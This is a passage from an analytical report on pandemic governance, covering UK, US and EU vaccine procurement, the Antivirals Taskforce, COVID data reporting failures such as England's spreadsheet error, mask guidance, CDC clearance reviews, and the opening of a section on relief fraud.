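Large deals would normally have needed approval from the business department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, one after another. The taskforce instead took them to a panel of four ministers: Alok Sharma for business, Hancock for health, Steve Barclay for the Treasury and Lord Agnew for the Cabinet Office. Everyone who could refuse a deal was in the same meeting, whereas the PPE Cell had passed each offer through eight teams in turn.

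The panel first met on 27 August 2020, so it cannot explain the speed of the taskforce's early deals. Before then, the Treasury approved each request for money separately, often within 24 to 48 hours. By late July it had approved a total of £1.3 billion, according to Catherine Little, who ran public spending at the Treasury during the pandemic (*Module 4 — HM Treasury statement*, 2024).

Little and Bingham give different accounts of how the taskforce's overall budget was approved. The taskforce asked for £5.3 billion on 3 July, and on 22 July Bingham complained to Johnson that approval was taking too long. Little says that the Treasury had not refused or delayed any deal, that nobody had told it of any complaint, and that the taskforce had revised its request several times in two weeks. Barclay approved £5.23 billion on 31 July, though the final terms took until September.

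Bingham still considers this too slow but accepts that it did not delay the work, because the taskforce could negotiate in the meantime and needed formal consent only for binding contracts. Her better complaint was about the standard form for business cases, which often ran to over 100 pages and had no section on whether the science was sound.

Her relations with the Cabinet Office were worse. It wanted progress spreadsheets twice a week, and it blocked advertising for a national register of trial volunteers although the taskforce's approved budget covered it. Even so, more than 500,000 people had joined the register by mid-2021.

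In July 2020 the National Audit Office proposed to examine the taskforce, which had not yet signed a contract for any vaccine. After Bingham objected, the auditors waited a month. She later wrote to the head of the office that the audit had obstructed her team at a crucial time and should have started in November or later. The auditors had hoped early scrutiny would help officials spot risks in time to act on them. That was a reasonable aim in a year when other officials were buying billions of pounds' worth of unusable gowns and masks, but it required knowledge of vaccines that Bingham thought the auditors lacked.

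### How many vaccines to back

In April 2020, vaccine experts told Bingham that a COVID-19 vaccine already in human trials had about a 15% chance of working, and that one not yet in human trials had a 10% chance or lower. Because any single vaccine was likely to fail, the taskforce bought several.

To find the chance that at least one of them works, calculate the chance that they all fail and subtract it from one. If each of *n* vaccines has a chance *p* of success, and one result has no bearing on another, then:

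chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Vaccines backed | If each has a 15% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% |
| 7 | 68% | 52% |
| 12 | 86% | 72% |

The taskforce first thought it might need 12 vaccines but settled on seven. By the experts' estimates, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that all seven would fail, or almost one in two using the lower estimate of each vaccine's chance of success.

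The true risk was probably higher because the vaccines' results were correlated. The seven vaccines used four technologies. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA. AstraZeneca and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. Novavax and the GSK-Sanofi partnership used a viral protein with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and Valneva used inactivated whole virus.

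Suppose each technology has a 30% chance of working against the new virus, and each vaccine based on a working technology has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each vaccine still has a 15% chance overall (0.3 × 0.5), but when a technology fails, so does every vaccine that uses it. This lowers the chance of at least one success from 68% to 60%. If all seven vaccines had used the same technology, the chance would have been only 30%, so buying different kinds of vaccine mattered more than buying many.

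Six of the seven also targeted the spike protein, and nobody had developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus. Suppose there was a 50% chance that no vaccine could work, and that otherwise each had an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one of the seven worked would then be 46%, even if they all used different technologies.

Shared causes also make it more likely that many vaccines succeed together. All seven eventually won British approval. If each had had an independent 15% chance, the odds against all seven succeeding would have been about 585,000 to one. The experts were probably too pessimistic, and the spike was a good target for all the vaccines that used it. But only two had approval by the end of 2020. GSK and Sanofi had to redesign their vaccine, which the taskforce had included as a reliable reserve, and did not win approval until December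 2022.

The purchase made sense even on pessimistic assumptions. Contracts for all seven vaccines could cost up to £3.7 billion, and by early December the government had agreed to pay £914 million of that up front. The taskforce's officials estimated that successful vaccines would be worth between £10 billion and £200 billion to the economy. Bingham dismissed the range as speculation, but even a 46% chance of the lowest benefit was worth an expected £4.6 billion, more than the maximum cost of all seven contracts.

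When several vaccines worked, Britain had more doses than it needed. It promised to give 100 million to other countries, and in March 2022 the Treasury expected another 75 million, worth £1.4 billion, to be left over by the end of the year. Large orders for booster doses in 2021 added to the surplus.

### Choosing Pfizer over Moderna

Dix's team started with about 190 vaccines. It ruled out those that could not enter human trials in 2020 and those whose makers had no convincing plan for mass production. Ministers had expected to back a vaccine from Imperial College London, but the experts doubted that anyone could make it at scale.

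The UK Vaccine Taskforce put Pfizer ahead of Moderna, although Moderna also seemed an obvious choice because it had been first to design a vaccine. Moderna wanted full payment in advance and would not answer detailed questions about its factories, and the Taskforce estimated that its doses might reach Britain up to four months after Pfizer's. Britain placed only a small order with Moderna, in November. Dix had doubted that Moderna would deliver early, and he was right.

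In July 2020, just before Britain signed outline terms with Pfizer and BioNTech for 40 million doses, the companies warned that the American government planned to requisition all the available vaccine. Britain could protect its order only by agreeing within 24 hours to cover the companies' legal liability. Officials had already worked out what this might cost, and they met the deadline. Britain became the first country to sign outline terms for the vaccine and completed the contract in October.

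The taskforce needed more than a faster approval procedure. It had to know which offer was worth accepting, and it had prepared for the liability question before anyone set a deadline.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American programme had more money and stronger legal powers. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, led it, and the health and defence departments supplied specialists in drug development, logistics and contracting. The programme supported two companies in each of three vaccine technologies.

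Federal agencies mostly used agreements that they could award quickly and negotiate individually. By 30 September 2021 the United States had committed at least $28.2 billion to buy 1.7 billion doses from six companies. Some of that money paid for production before the trials had finished. In July 2020, for example, Novavax received a $1.6 billion contract for 100 million doses, which exposed the government to the risk of manufacturing problems as well as the risk that the vaccine would not work. Novavax used American funding to begin large-scale manufacturing that autumn, but then had trouble producing one of the ingredients. Even Britain, which had hosted a large trial of the vaccine, did not approve it until February 2022.

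Five of the six agreements put government officials inside the companies' plants, where they could see production problems early. All six companies benefited from the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. If two vaccine makers wanted the same filters, the one with an American priority order got them first.

The priority orders helped American factories partly by making manufacturers elsewhere wait for supplies. In early 2021 European manufacturers were short of filters, tubes and the plastic bags in which they grew vaccine ingredients, and EU officials met regularly with American officials about shortages linked to the orders. The law behind them could also keep finished doses in the United States. The British government worried about this throughout 2020, and was relieved that Pfizer's European doses came from Belgium and that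 BioNTech, a German company, held the rights.

### From four countries to twenty-seven

The EU had no body that could buy an unproven vaccine for its members. Health is mainly a national responsibility, and the EU's joint purchasing scheme was too slow for an emergency. In April 2020 the member states changed the rules so that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could negotiate on their behalf. The Commission started talking to companies later that month, but without a mandate or a strategy.

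France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands formed the Inclusive Vaccine Alliance on their own in May, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal to supply it with up to 400 million doses. Five days later the European Commission took over the agreement for all 27 countries. The takeover came two months after Britain publicly launched its taskforce and one month after the United States announced Operation Warp Speed.

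Each EU government had a seat on a steering board that oversaw the negotiations and approved every contract before it was signed. Officials from seven of the countries and the Commission negotiated the contracts. Board members did not need any particular expertise, and the Commission had not considered what skills the negotiators would need. The European Court of Auditors contrasted this with the British and American programmes, which had brought in supply chain specialists.

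The EU's negotiators settled price, quantity and liability with a company before inviting it to submit a formal bid, usually within about 10 days. Around 40% of the marks for a bid depended on production capacity, but the negotiators had not examined the companies' factories and suppliers beforehand, and by then it was too late to do so properly. Four of the six companies that won contracts in 2020 got full marks for their capacity in the EU, but the marks were a poor predictor of which companies would deliver on time.

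Britain could have joined, and Treasury officials advised Barclay to do so in June because a larger group would have more bargaining power and might get some of the first doses. He was reluctant to hand control to the Commission, and Sharma agreed with him. Bingham objected that Britain would have no say in choosing vaccines, would have to abandon its deal with AstraZeneca, and could not approach other companies that the EU might want to talk to. By then Britain had a working team and the AstraZeneca deal, so staying out was the better choice, though the officials' argument would have been stronger two months earlier.

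### What each buyer got

The figures below come from the European Court of Auditors, except for the doses per resident and the American price, which are calculated from its totals.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing programme launched (2020) | 17 April | 15 May | 18 June |
| Priority over other customers | In four of the first five contracts | Through the Defense Production Act | Not explicit in any of the eight advance purchase agreements |
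| Liability for side effects | Government covered the companies | Companies immune from lawsuits | Patients could sue, and governments usually paid |
| Average price per dose | About £10 (€12) | About $17 (€14) | About €15 |
| Doses secured per resident | 6.2 by September 2021 | 5.1 by September 2021 | 10.3 by November 2021, including options |

The EU had ordered enough vaccine but ran short in early 2021 because most of it was due later. Its contracts from 2020 covered almost two billion doses, about 4.4 per resident, compared with 5.3 in Britain. But a dose delivered in January 2021 was worth far more than one delivered in December.

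The contracts gave the EU little power to insist on early delivery. Most delivery schedules were provisional, and four of its 11 contracts exempted the company from liability for delays. British contracts had no penalties for late delivery either, so the main difference was that they promised Britain priority. The EU obtained stronger terms in 2021, when it had more experience and the shortage was easing. By November 2021 it had signed contracts worth €71 billion.

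### AstraZeneca's missing doses

Britain and the EU signed their final contracts with AstraZeneca within days of each other in late August 2020. On 4 December the company told the Commission that it could not deliver the agreed quantity on time. In the first three months of 2021 it supplied 30 million doses to the EU instead of 120 million. The missing 90 million would have given a first injection to about a quarter of the EU's adults.

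On 30 January, the Commission began requiring companies to get permission to export vaccines. That spring it took AstraZeneca to court in Brussels. The court ruled in June that the company had intentionally broken its contract and given Britain priority by keeping two plants, one in Oxford and one run by Halix in the Netherlands, from supplying the EU. It ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The two sides settled in September on a new delivery schedule running to March 2022.

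Britain may have fared better because of its earlier commitments; the signing dates of the final contracts cannot explain the difference. Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, argued in January 2021 that Britain had three more months than the EU to fix production problems because it had agreed its deal earlier. He had an interest in blaming the timing, but Britain's early work on factories supports him. In February 2020, nearly 40 British companies, universities and other organisations began helping Oxford prepare for mass production. In April, ministers pressed the university about a proposed deal with the American company Merck, fearing that supply would depend on a single firm, and the talks ended. Oxford turned to AstraZeneca, and in May the Treasury agreed to pay for manufacturing. The taskforce later paid for equipment at Oxford Biomedica, a company that could start production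 sooner than a new plant.

Because Britain started early, its producers ran into manufacturing problems in the summer and autumn of 2020, before regulators had authorised the vaccine. Oxford's vaccine grows in living cells, and by June it was clear that the large tanks would yield much less than small laboratory batches had suggested. Britain had hoped for 30 million doses in September and got none. The Commission did not set up a team to deal with manufacturing until February 2021, eight months after it started buying.

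The wording of the contracts decided who bore the shortage. Britain had a promise of priority, whereas the EU had only AstraZeneca's "best reasonable efforts" and its assurance that no other contract conflicted with the EU's. The court found that the company had broken its obligations, but it ruled in June, too late to help with the shortage in February. If the EU had secured a priority clause as strong as Britain's, AstraZeneca would have owed both customers priority without having any more doses to deliver.

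Britain's promised priority also had limits, because one of its contracts applied it only to doses made in Britain. When the EU threatened in March 2021 to block exports from Halix, the Treasury heard that losing the expected 11 million doses would delay vaccination by about a month. Britain still expected to meet its target of offering every adult a vaccine by the end of July. The date on the final contract mattered least, and early investment in factories therefore probably mattered most, because it produced the doses that the priority clause then kept in the country.

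### The case for the European approach

Joint buying stopped 27 governments from bidding against each other, as American states had done for masks. Without it, Germany and France could probably have secured doses early while smaller and poorer members waited. The four-country alliance was already moving toward that outcome. These are strong reasons to buy together, but they don't explain why the joint team lacked manufacturing experts.

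The argument about price is weaker. The EU paid a higher average price than Britain, partly because it placed later and larger orders for the more expensive mRNA vaccines, so the averages do not show who got the better deal for the same product. Any saving was small compared with the losses from waiting. Paying €5 more for each of the 952 million doses delivered by the end of 2021 would have cost under €5 billion, or about three hours of the EU's economic output. Paying more would not by itself have produced more vaccine in January 2021, but spending the same money on factories in summer 2020 might have.

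The EU held out longest on liability. American law protected manufacturers from lawsuits altogether, and they wanted the same protection in Europe. The EU insisted that people harmed by a defective vaccine must still be able to sue. Member states would then usually pay the compensation and legal costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent, deliberately done wrong or broken manufacturing rules. Britain's government took on almost unlimited liability and accepted some terms it would normally have refused. In practice, taxpayers carried most of the risk in all three places.

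The EU also kept exporting vaccines while its own people waited for doses. It blocked one shipment under the permit scheme, and its factories supplied much of the vaccine that Britain used. European leaders could fairly complain that other countries benefited from the EU's openness.

The EU's supply improved quickly after the first months of 2021. Extra deliveries from Pfizer made up for much of the shortage, and by the end of the summer the EU had enough vaccine for at least 70% of its adults. By the end of the year it had fully vaccinated 80% of them. The EU did well over the year as a whole, but its shortage came when doses would have done the most good, because few people had any immunity in January.

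In March 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, personally conducted the preliminary negotiations with Pfizer for up to 1.8 billion more doses, bypassing the joint negotiating team. The auditors asked for records of these talks and received none. In January 2022 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission's handling of a request for her text messages with Pfizer's chief executive. The doses were for 2022 and 2023, so the need for speed is a weak justification for how the talks were handled.

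### The Antivirals Taskforce

In April 2021 Johnson announced a second taskforce, to find by that autumn two antiviral drugs that people could take at home. Like the first, it had a chair from outside the civil service, Eddie Gray, and took its deals to a panel of ministers. If a taskforce were enough to make government fast, this one should have been fast too.

The health department first asked for money in February 2021, but the Treasury found the proposal too vague and approved an initial £621.5 million only on 17 June. Negotiations with drug companies started after that, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce had negotiated deals and got them approved individually while it was still arguing about its total budget. The expected price of the first batch of one drug then rose almost fiftyfold. By September the taskforce's steering group had not met for months, and Barclay doubted that the evidence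 justified buying more.

When the Omicron variant arrived in late November, the health department wanted a decision within 24 hours on a much larger order. The Treasury hesitated because most of the pills would arrive too late for that winter. On 8 December Gray wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by the delay. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, reluctantly agreed later that month to 4.25 million more doses, bringing the total to 4.98 million. Omicron proved milder than feared, and few people needed the drugs. The Treasury puts the cost of unused doses at over £3 billion.

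Bingham attributes the difference to the second taskforce's less clear remit and to the drugs, since antivirals take longer to develop and there were only two to consider. There was also less reason to hurry. In 2020 ministers saw vaccines as the way out of lockdown and would accept almost any financial risk to get them, but by the time the second taskforce began, the vaccines were working. The comparison doesn't isolate any one cause, but it suggests that a taskforce is fast only when ministers badly want what it is buying and there is something good to buy. In hindsight, the Treasury's doubts also seem more reasonable than the demand for a decision in a day.

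People whose immune systems could not respond to vaccines had the most to lose from slow work on treatments. A lawyer for Clinically Vulnerable Families told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that treatments had been the "poor relation" of the vaccine programme. In 2020, Bingham had advised against adding treatments other than antibodies to her taskforce's work because she feared the taskforce would be spread too thin. She reached a provisional deal for Evusheld, an AstraZeneca antibody that could protect about 500,000 such people, but the health department decided not to buy it. She considers that decision a serious mistake, but officials doubted how well the drug worked, particularly against Omicron.

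### After Bingham

Bingham left in December 2020, a month later than planned. Dix took over but, by her account, never received an appointment letter or the same authority, and he resigned. Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK who had reviewed the taskforce's work, later chaired it, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Bingham says civil servants gradually removed the industry experts and that the team began to treat companies as adversaries.

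She gives the Valneva contract as an example. The government cancelled it in September 2021, a few weeks before a large trial found the vaccine safe and effective. According to Little, the government cancelled because another study had shown the vaccine to be ineffective as a third dose, which was what Britain needed by then. That was a good reason not to use it for boosters, but Bingham was also thinking about the next pandemic, and wanted to keep the company's Scottish factory and a vaccine that used the whole virus.

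The taskforce closed in October 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took over its work on vaccine supply, and the Office for Life Sciences took over its work on manufacturing. Within a year the government was using the vaccine taskforce as the model for a taskforce on AI.

Britain's manufacturing plans had mixed results. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about £280 million to a national vaccine manufacturing centre near Oxford, but the project ran late and over budget. In April 2022 the centre was sold unfinished to the American company Catalent, which paused work that November. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) also cites Dix's evidence about a failed attempt to have GSK make COVID-19 vaccines in Britain. The government has since agreed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, whose new British plant could make up to 250 million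 doses a year in a pandemic. Bingham objects that this ties the country to mRNA, when the next virus may need a different type of vaccine. Starmer (2026), responding as prime minister to the Inquiry's vaccine report, still listed manufacturing among the areas that needed more work.

Bingham does not want another Vaccine Taskforce. She argues that a competent government would keep expertise and industry contacts between pandemics, so it would not have to assemble them in six weeks.

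## 2020 to 2022: late health data and late official guidance

Officials deciding where to send ventilators or when to close schools needed to know how many people were infected and where. For much of 2020, the US federal government could not reliably tell them. Volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project, which began at The Atlantic, collected state figures every day. The project's *Our Analysis* reports that two presidential administrations and agencies including the CDC used the results. Johns Hopkins University's widely watched dashboard had not used CDC data since February 2020 and relied largely on state databases, according to Popular Science's *Where to get reliable COVID-19 data*.

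### From the laboratory to the national total

A positive American test became part of the national count in four steps:

1. A clinic took the swab and sent it to a laboratory with an order form.
2. The laboratory reported the result to the state or local health department.
3. Health department staff removed duplicates and tried to fill in missing details, often by phoning the patient.
4. The state sent a daily total to the CDC and, later, a record of each case without the patient's name.

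Laboratories could pass on only what clinics had written down, and many forms lacked a phone number, an address or the patient's race. Many laboratories reported electronically, but others, including some new to this work, sent faxes. Houston's county health department received hundreds of pages at a time, and Washington State used National Guard members to type results into its database. By the end of May 2020, the CDC had records of 1.3 million cases, of which 45% included the patient's race and ethnicity and 22% included whether the patient had other illnesses.

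The CDC could not require states to report data, although states could require laboratories to do so. Each state chose its own software and definitions, so their totals were not always comparable. In spring 2020, several states and the CDC itself combined antibody tests with diagnostic tests in their counts, which made testing look more extensive than it was. Death counts were late because death certificates took an average of two weeks to process, and sometimes eight or more.

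In 2006 Congress told HHS to build a national network for sharing public health data, but auditors found little progress in 2017, according to GAO's *COVID-19 HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021).

More legal power would have solved only part of the problem. The CARES Act of March 2020 required laboratories to report every COVID-19 test. HHS did not specify the details until June and gave laboratories until August to comply, and even then they could not report information that clinics had left off the form. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, says in *CDC and HHS Failed to Track COVID-19 Data* that good federal figures on cases, tests and hospitals became available only in December 2020 and January 2021.

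### The July 2020 switch of hospital reporting

Since 2005 hospitals had used a CDC system, the National Healthcare Safety Network, to report infections that patients caught during treatment. On 29 March 2020 Vice President Mike Pence asked them to use it to report their numbers of beds and COVID-19 patients too. On 10 April HHS opened its own database, HHS Protect, to which hospitals could report through a private company, TeleTracking. The company had won a $10 million, six-month contract, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2020). On 10 July HHS told hospitals that within days they must stop sending these figures to the CDC.

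HHS officials argued that only 85% of hospitals were reporting to the CDC and that HHS needed data from all of them. They also wanted to allocate remdesivir, a scarce antiviral drug, based on where patients were. The White House task force had told the CDC to add questions about remdesivir within four days. The CDC replied that it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires agencies to take steps such as seeking public comment before collecting information from more than ten people.

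The law was an obstacle, but the health secretary could probably have waived it, because since 2016 the secretary has had the power to do so for voluntary data collection in a public health emergency. HHS began asking about remdesivir through HHS Protect on 15 July and started seeking comments on the reporting burden in September.

Critics objected to changing systems during a surge. Hospital staff interviewed by NPR were used to the CDC's system and described no problems with it. *COVID-19 Hospital Data System That Bypasses CDC Plagued By Delays, Inaccuracies* (2020), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, covers the new system's first two weeks. The CDC had published estimates three times a week, but those on the new site were more than a week old. The site showed Arizona with 82 fewer COVID-19 patients than before, even though the share of beds in use had jumped from 24% to 42%. It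 also showed Rhode Island's hospitals as more than 100% full. HHS said that 92% of hospitals had reported something in the past week, but its calculation left out veterans' and rehabilitation hospitals.

Later assessments of the HHS figures conflicted. In November 2020 Charles Piller reported in *Science* that the figures disagreed with state data and other federal sources, according to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition. Two months later, the COVID Tracking Project's *America’s Most Reliable Pandemic Data Are Now at Risk* (2021) called the figures the best public data on the pandemic. The switch had at first dismayed the project's analysts, which makes their later praise somewhat more credible.

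Much of the improvement probably did not depend on the new system. HHS clarified its definitions, including what counted as an intensive care bed, which had confused many hospitals. From September 2020 hospitals also had to report data to receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. HHS officials told GAO that more hospitals reported after this change. By June 2021 federal teams had used the data to flag about 2,600 possible shortages of beds, staff or supplies, and states had resolved about 1,500 of these themselves.

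HHS was right to want complete daily figures. But it could have tied the payment rule to the CDC's system, or run both systems until the new one worked. In December 2022 hospitals went back to reporting through the CDC's network.

### The English spreadsheet failure

England avoided many of these problems because it collected test results nationally, but this also meant that one fault could affect the whole country. Laboratories sent results to Public Health England, which passed positive cases to the contact tracers at NHS Test and Trace. One step used an old Excel file format that holds 65,536 rows, one-sixteenth as many as the newer format. Each test took up several rows, so a file could hold only about 1,400 cases.

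As testing grew in September 2020, some files exceeded the limit. From 25 September to 2 October, 15,841 positive cases were missing from both the published totals and the tracers' lists. The patients got their results as usual, but tracers did not ask them whom they had met.

Public Health England discovered the problem on the night of Friday 2 October, and tracers began calling the next morning. Hancock said in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that they had reached 51% of the patients by 9 am on Monday. Harding (2020), the head of NHS Test and Trace, told Parliament that they eventually reached 79%. They notified 76% of the contacts these patients named, though only just over half of the contacts confirmed receiving the message.

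The error went unnoticed for a week and was then corrected within hours. Comparing the number of records sent and received each day would have revealed it almost immediately. The government already knew the system was out of date. Pulse Today reported that Hancock had decided in July to replace it, and that contracts for the new one followed in August.

### Did the delay cause 125,000 infections?

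Some areas lost many more records than others, apparently by chance. This created a natural experiment, in which an accident divides people into groups much as a researcher would at random. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, the economists Fetzer and Graeber (2020) estimated the number of late referrals in each of 315 English districts by comparing successive versions of the published data. They then compared how infections changed in districts with many late referrals and in those with few. The number of late referrals in a district was unrelated to its population or to its infection trends shortly before the error.

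Infections and deaths rose faster in the worst-affected districts. The economists linked the delay to about 127,000 to 185,000 extra cases and about 1,500 to 2,000 extra deaths. They warned against taking these numbers at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow in a straight line. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), estimated that timely tracing was associated with 63% fewer new infections over six weeks. The Johns Hopkins review *Does Contact Tracing Work?* praised the design but noted that unmeasured local differences could still have affected the result.

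Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, followed individuals instead of districts. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing took six days after the test in the delayed group and three in the comparison group. The delay should have affected people exposed to the patients' infected contacts, since those contacts had not been told to isolate. Among people exposed outside the home, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. But most recorded contacts were within households, where the delay made no clear difference. The two groups also had similar rates of hospital admission and death.

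This study could also miss infections because it counted only contacts whom patients had named, and it included too few deaths to detect a small difference. Some of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over Public Health England's work, but the study's results were unfavourable to contact tracing. The researchers criticised the economists for counting cases by the wrong dates and noted that infections were already rising faster in some regions.

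A rough calculation suggests that the larger estimates are too high. Even the lowest implies eight extra cases for each delayed one. If each infected person infects 1.3 others five days later, one extra infection leads to about 13 in total over 25 days, so each delayed case would have had to cause about 0.6 extra infections at the start. But the delayed patients averaged fewer than 0.2 recorded infected contacts. Each of those contacts would have had to infect more than three additional people because a call came three days late, which is hard to believe unless most infected contacts were never named or tested.

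The delay probably caused some infections, but far fewer than 127,000. Tracing was already slow for everyone else, so three more days may have mattered less than in a faster system. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2025 review, found the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive because 12 of the 13 studies it considered were models.

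### A random sample in three weeks

Britain's best measure of the epidemic was the Coronavirus Infection Survey. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), with the University of Oxford and other partners, swabbed a random sample of people at home whether or not they felt ill, so the results did not depend on who came forward for a test. The government announced the survey on 23 April 2020, fieldwork began three days later, and the first results came out on 14 May. They suggested that about 148,000 people in England, or 0.27% of those living outside hospitals and care homes, had the virus at any one time.

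The first estimate came from about 10,700 people. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* is infected, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error was roughly 0.1 percentage points in either direction. The estimate was too imprecise to track infections in a particular town, but precise enough to show whether England had 100,000 infections or a million.

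The survey started quickly because the ONS already had a list of households that had taken part in its earlier surveys and agreed to be contacted again. Oxford supplied medical expertise, a contractor supplied fieldworkers, and the results did not have to pass through dozens of local systems. Participants received £50 for the first visit and £25 for each later one. The survey was expanded that autumn by the government, which aimed to test 150,000 people in England every fortnight, and eventually cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

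The decision to run the survey came only after the first peak. In mid-March 2020, testing a sample of 10,700 people over two weeks would have used about 15% of Britain's daily testing capacity. That would have been a hard choice when hospitals were short of tests, but ministers would have learned how far the virus had spread. The survey's weekly changes could also be misleading. On 2 October the ONS reported that growth might be slowing, with about one person in 500 infected in England. A week later it put the figure at one in 240.

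### Changing advice on masks

Health agencies also had to tell the public what to do while the evidence was incomplete.

| Date | Body | Advice to the general public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | World Health Organization (WHO) | People without symptoms do not need masks |
| Late February 2020 | CDC | Healthy people should not wear masks for protection |
| 3 April 2020 | CDC | Wear cloth coverings in public where it is hard to keep apart |
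| 6 April 2020 | WHO | Still no recommendation for healthy people |
| 5 June 2020 | WHO | Governments should encourage masks where the virus is widespread and people cannot keep apart |
| 13 May 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people can stop wearing masks in most places |
| 27 July 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people should wear them indoors in areas with substantial or high spread |

The WHO changed its advice on masks 63 days after the CDC did. It had wanted direct evidence that masks protected healthy people in ordinary life, and few trials had tested this. But by April it was clear that people without symptoms could spread the virus, so advising only the sick to wear masks no longer made much sense.

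Waiting for trials of masks would have taken too long. A Danish trial of about 6,000 people, published in November 2020, found infections in 1.8% of those advised to wear masks and 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In 2021 a much larger trial in Bangladeshi villages found that promoting masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. Researchers still disagree about how much masks help at the scale of a population.

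The uncertainty was a weak reason to advise against masks, though it did justify not promising much. Regulators rightly demand strong proof for drugs because a drug can injure the person who takes it. A cloth mask is cheap and does little harm, so a modest chance of benefit is enough to recommend it. The serious risk in February was that the public might buy medical masks that hospitals needed. Officials could have explained this and recommended homemade masks. The Czech government required face coverings outside the home from 19 March, and people sewed their own.

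American officials told people that masks would not protect them and that health workers needed masks. Many people found this contradictory. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, acknowledged that fear of shortages had influenced the advice. His admission made officials' decision to start recommending masks in April look less like a response to new evidence, and it gave people a reason to doubt later advice.

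An agency that fears another reversal may wait for stronger proof, but waiting also damages trust if people can see that the advice is out of date. The CDC explained its decisions poorly even when it moved fast. On 27 July 2021 it told vaccinated people in much of the country to wear masks again, partly because of a Massachusetts outbreak in which about three-quarters of the recorded cases were in vaccinated people, but it didn't publish the data until three days later.

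### Clearance and the CDC's 2022 review

Before the CDC issued guidance, a draft usually passed through several layers of scientific and managerial review. Important documents also went to HHS and the White House, and any office could ask for changes that sent the draft back. These reviews could catch errors and keep agencies from contradicting each other, but eight consecutive reviews of two days each would delay the guidance by 16 days.

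In spring 2020 the White House held up detailed CDC advice on reopening businesses and schools, and the agency published much of it only in mid-May, after many states had begun to reopen. On 24 August 2020 federal officials posted guidance on the CDC's website that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after close contact with a case. They did so over the objections of CDC scientists and without the usual scientific review. The CDC reversed the guidance on 18 September, 25 days later. A short review by the scientists responsible, with a fixed deadline, would probably have prevented both the delay in the reopening advice and the flawed testing guidance.

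In April 2022, CDC director Rochelle Walensky ordered a review of how the agency worked. An official from another part of HHS interviewed about 120 people inside and outside the CDC. When she presented the findings that August, Walensky admitted that the agency's performance had not reliably met expectations. It had taken too long to release data and scientific findings, and the public had found its guidance confusing and overwhelming.

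The review traced some of this to the agency's habits as a research institution. Scientists advanced partly by publishing papers, which gave them a reason to hold data back until an analysis was complete. Walensky wanted to reward practical results instead, release data earlier and write guidance in plain language. She also asked Congress for the power to require states to share data. These changes were sensible, but the review said less about political interference, which the CDC could not prevent by publishing faster.

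### Would better data have brought earlier action?

British ministers had out-of-date case figures in early 2020. According to Hallett's report of November 2025, some confirmed cases took up to three weeks to enter the official database. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told her inquiry that new cases might reflect infections from two weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in two weeks.

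Hallett nevertheless found that ministers knew enough by mid-February to act with far more urgency, and she called February a lost month. Scientists had known since January that the virus spread between people, and Wuhan's hospitals had already been overwhelmed. A crude estimate of deaths required no British data on the virus. If 80% of the UK's 67 million people caught a virus that killed 1% of those infected, about 536,000 would die.

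The case for waiting was stronger in February 2020 than it looks now. Britain had nine confirmed cases on 12 February. Countries had contained SARS in 2003 without national lockdowns, and estimates of the new virus's death rate were uncertain. In 2009 British planners had prepared for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but 457 occurred. A government that closed schools at every similar warning would do great harm and soon lose public support.

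This is a good argument against a lockdown in mid-February, but not against preparing. Enlisting more laboratories, counting hospital gowns and planning how to protect care homes would have cost little if the epidemic had never come. Better data would probably have mattered most in the second week of March, when ministers thought they had more time than they did.

The infection survey was running by autumn 2020, so that period can help test whether timely data led to faster decisions. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers recommended considering an immediate short lockdown. Johnson feared the economic damage and tried regional restrictions first. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice. By then, the number of COVID-19 patients in English hospitals had risen from under 2,000 to more than 10,000. The survey also covered Wales, where ministers began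 a 17-day lockdown on 23 October.

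## 2020 to 2026: fraud and mistaken payments as a cost of speed

Missing data cost governments money as well as slowing them down. In 2020 they paid out hundreds of billions of dollars and pounds before they could check who was applying. Some of the resulting fraud was unavoidable at that speed, as defenders of the relief programmes have argued, but officials also left out checks that would have taken seconds, and some programmes ran for months without them.

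### Fraud, error and money that nobody needed

Four kinds of loss are easy to confuse:

- Fraud is deliberate deception for gain. Someone who invents a hair salon and claims a grant for it commits fraud.
- Error is an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency, such as a hairdresser entering her takings where the form asks for profit.
- An improper payment, in American law, is any payment in the wrong amount or to someone ineligible. The term covers both fraud and error, and it even includes underpayments.
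- Unneeded support goes to people who qualify but would have managed without it. A salon that kept all its customers may have received a grant without breaking any rule, so estimates of fraud and improper payments leave it out.

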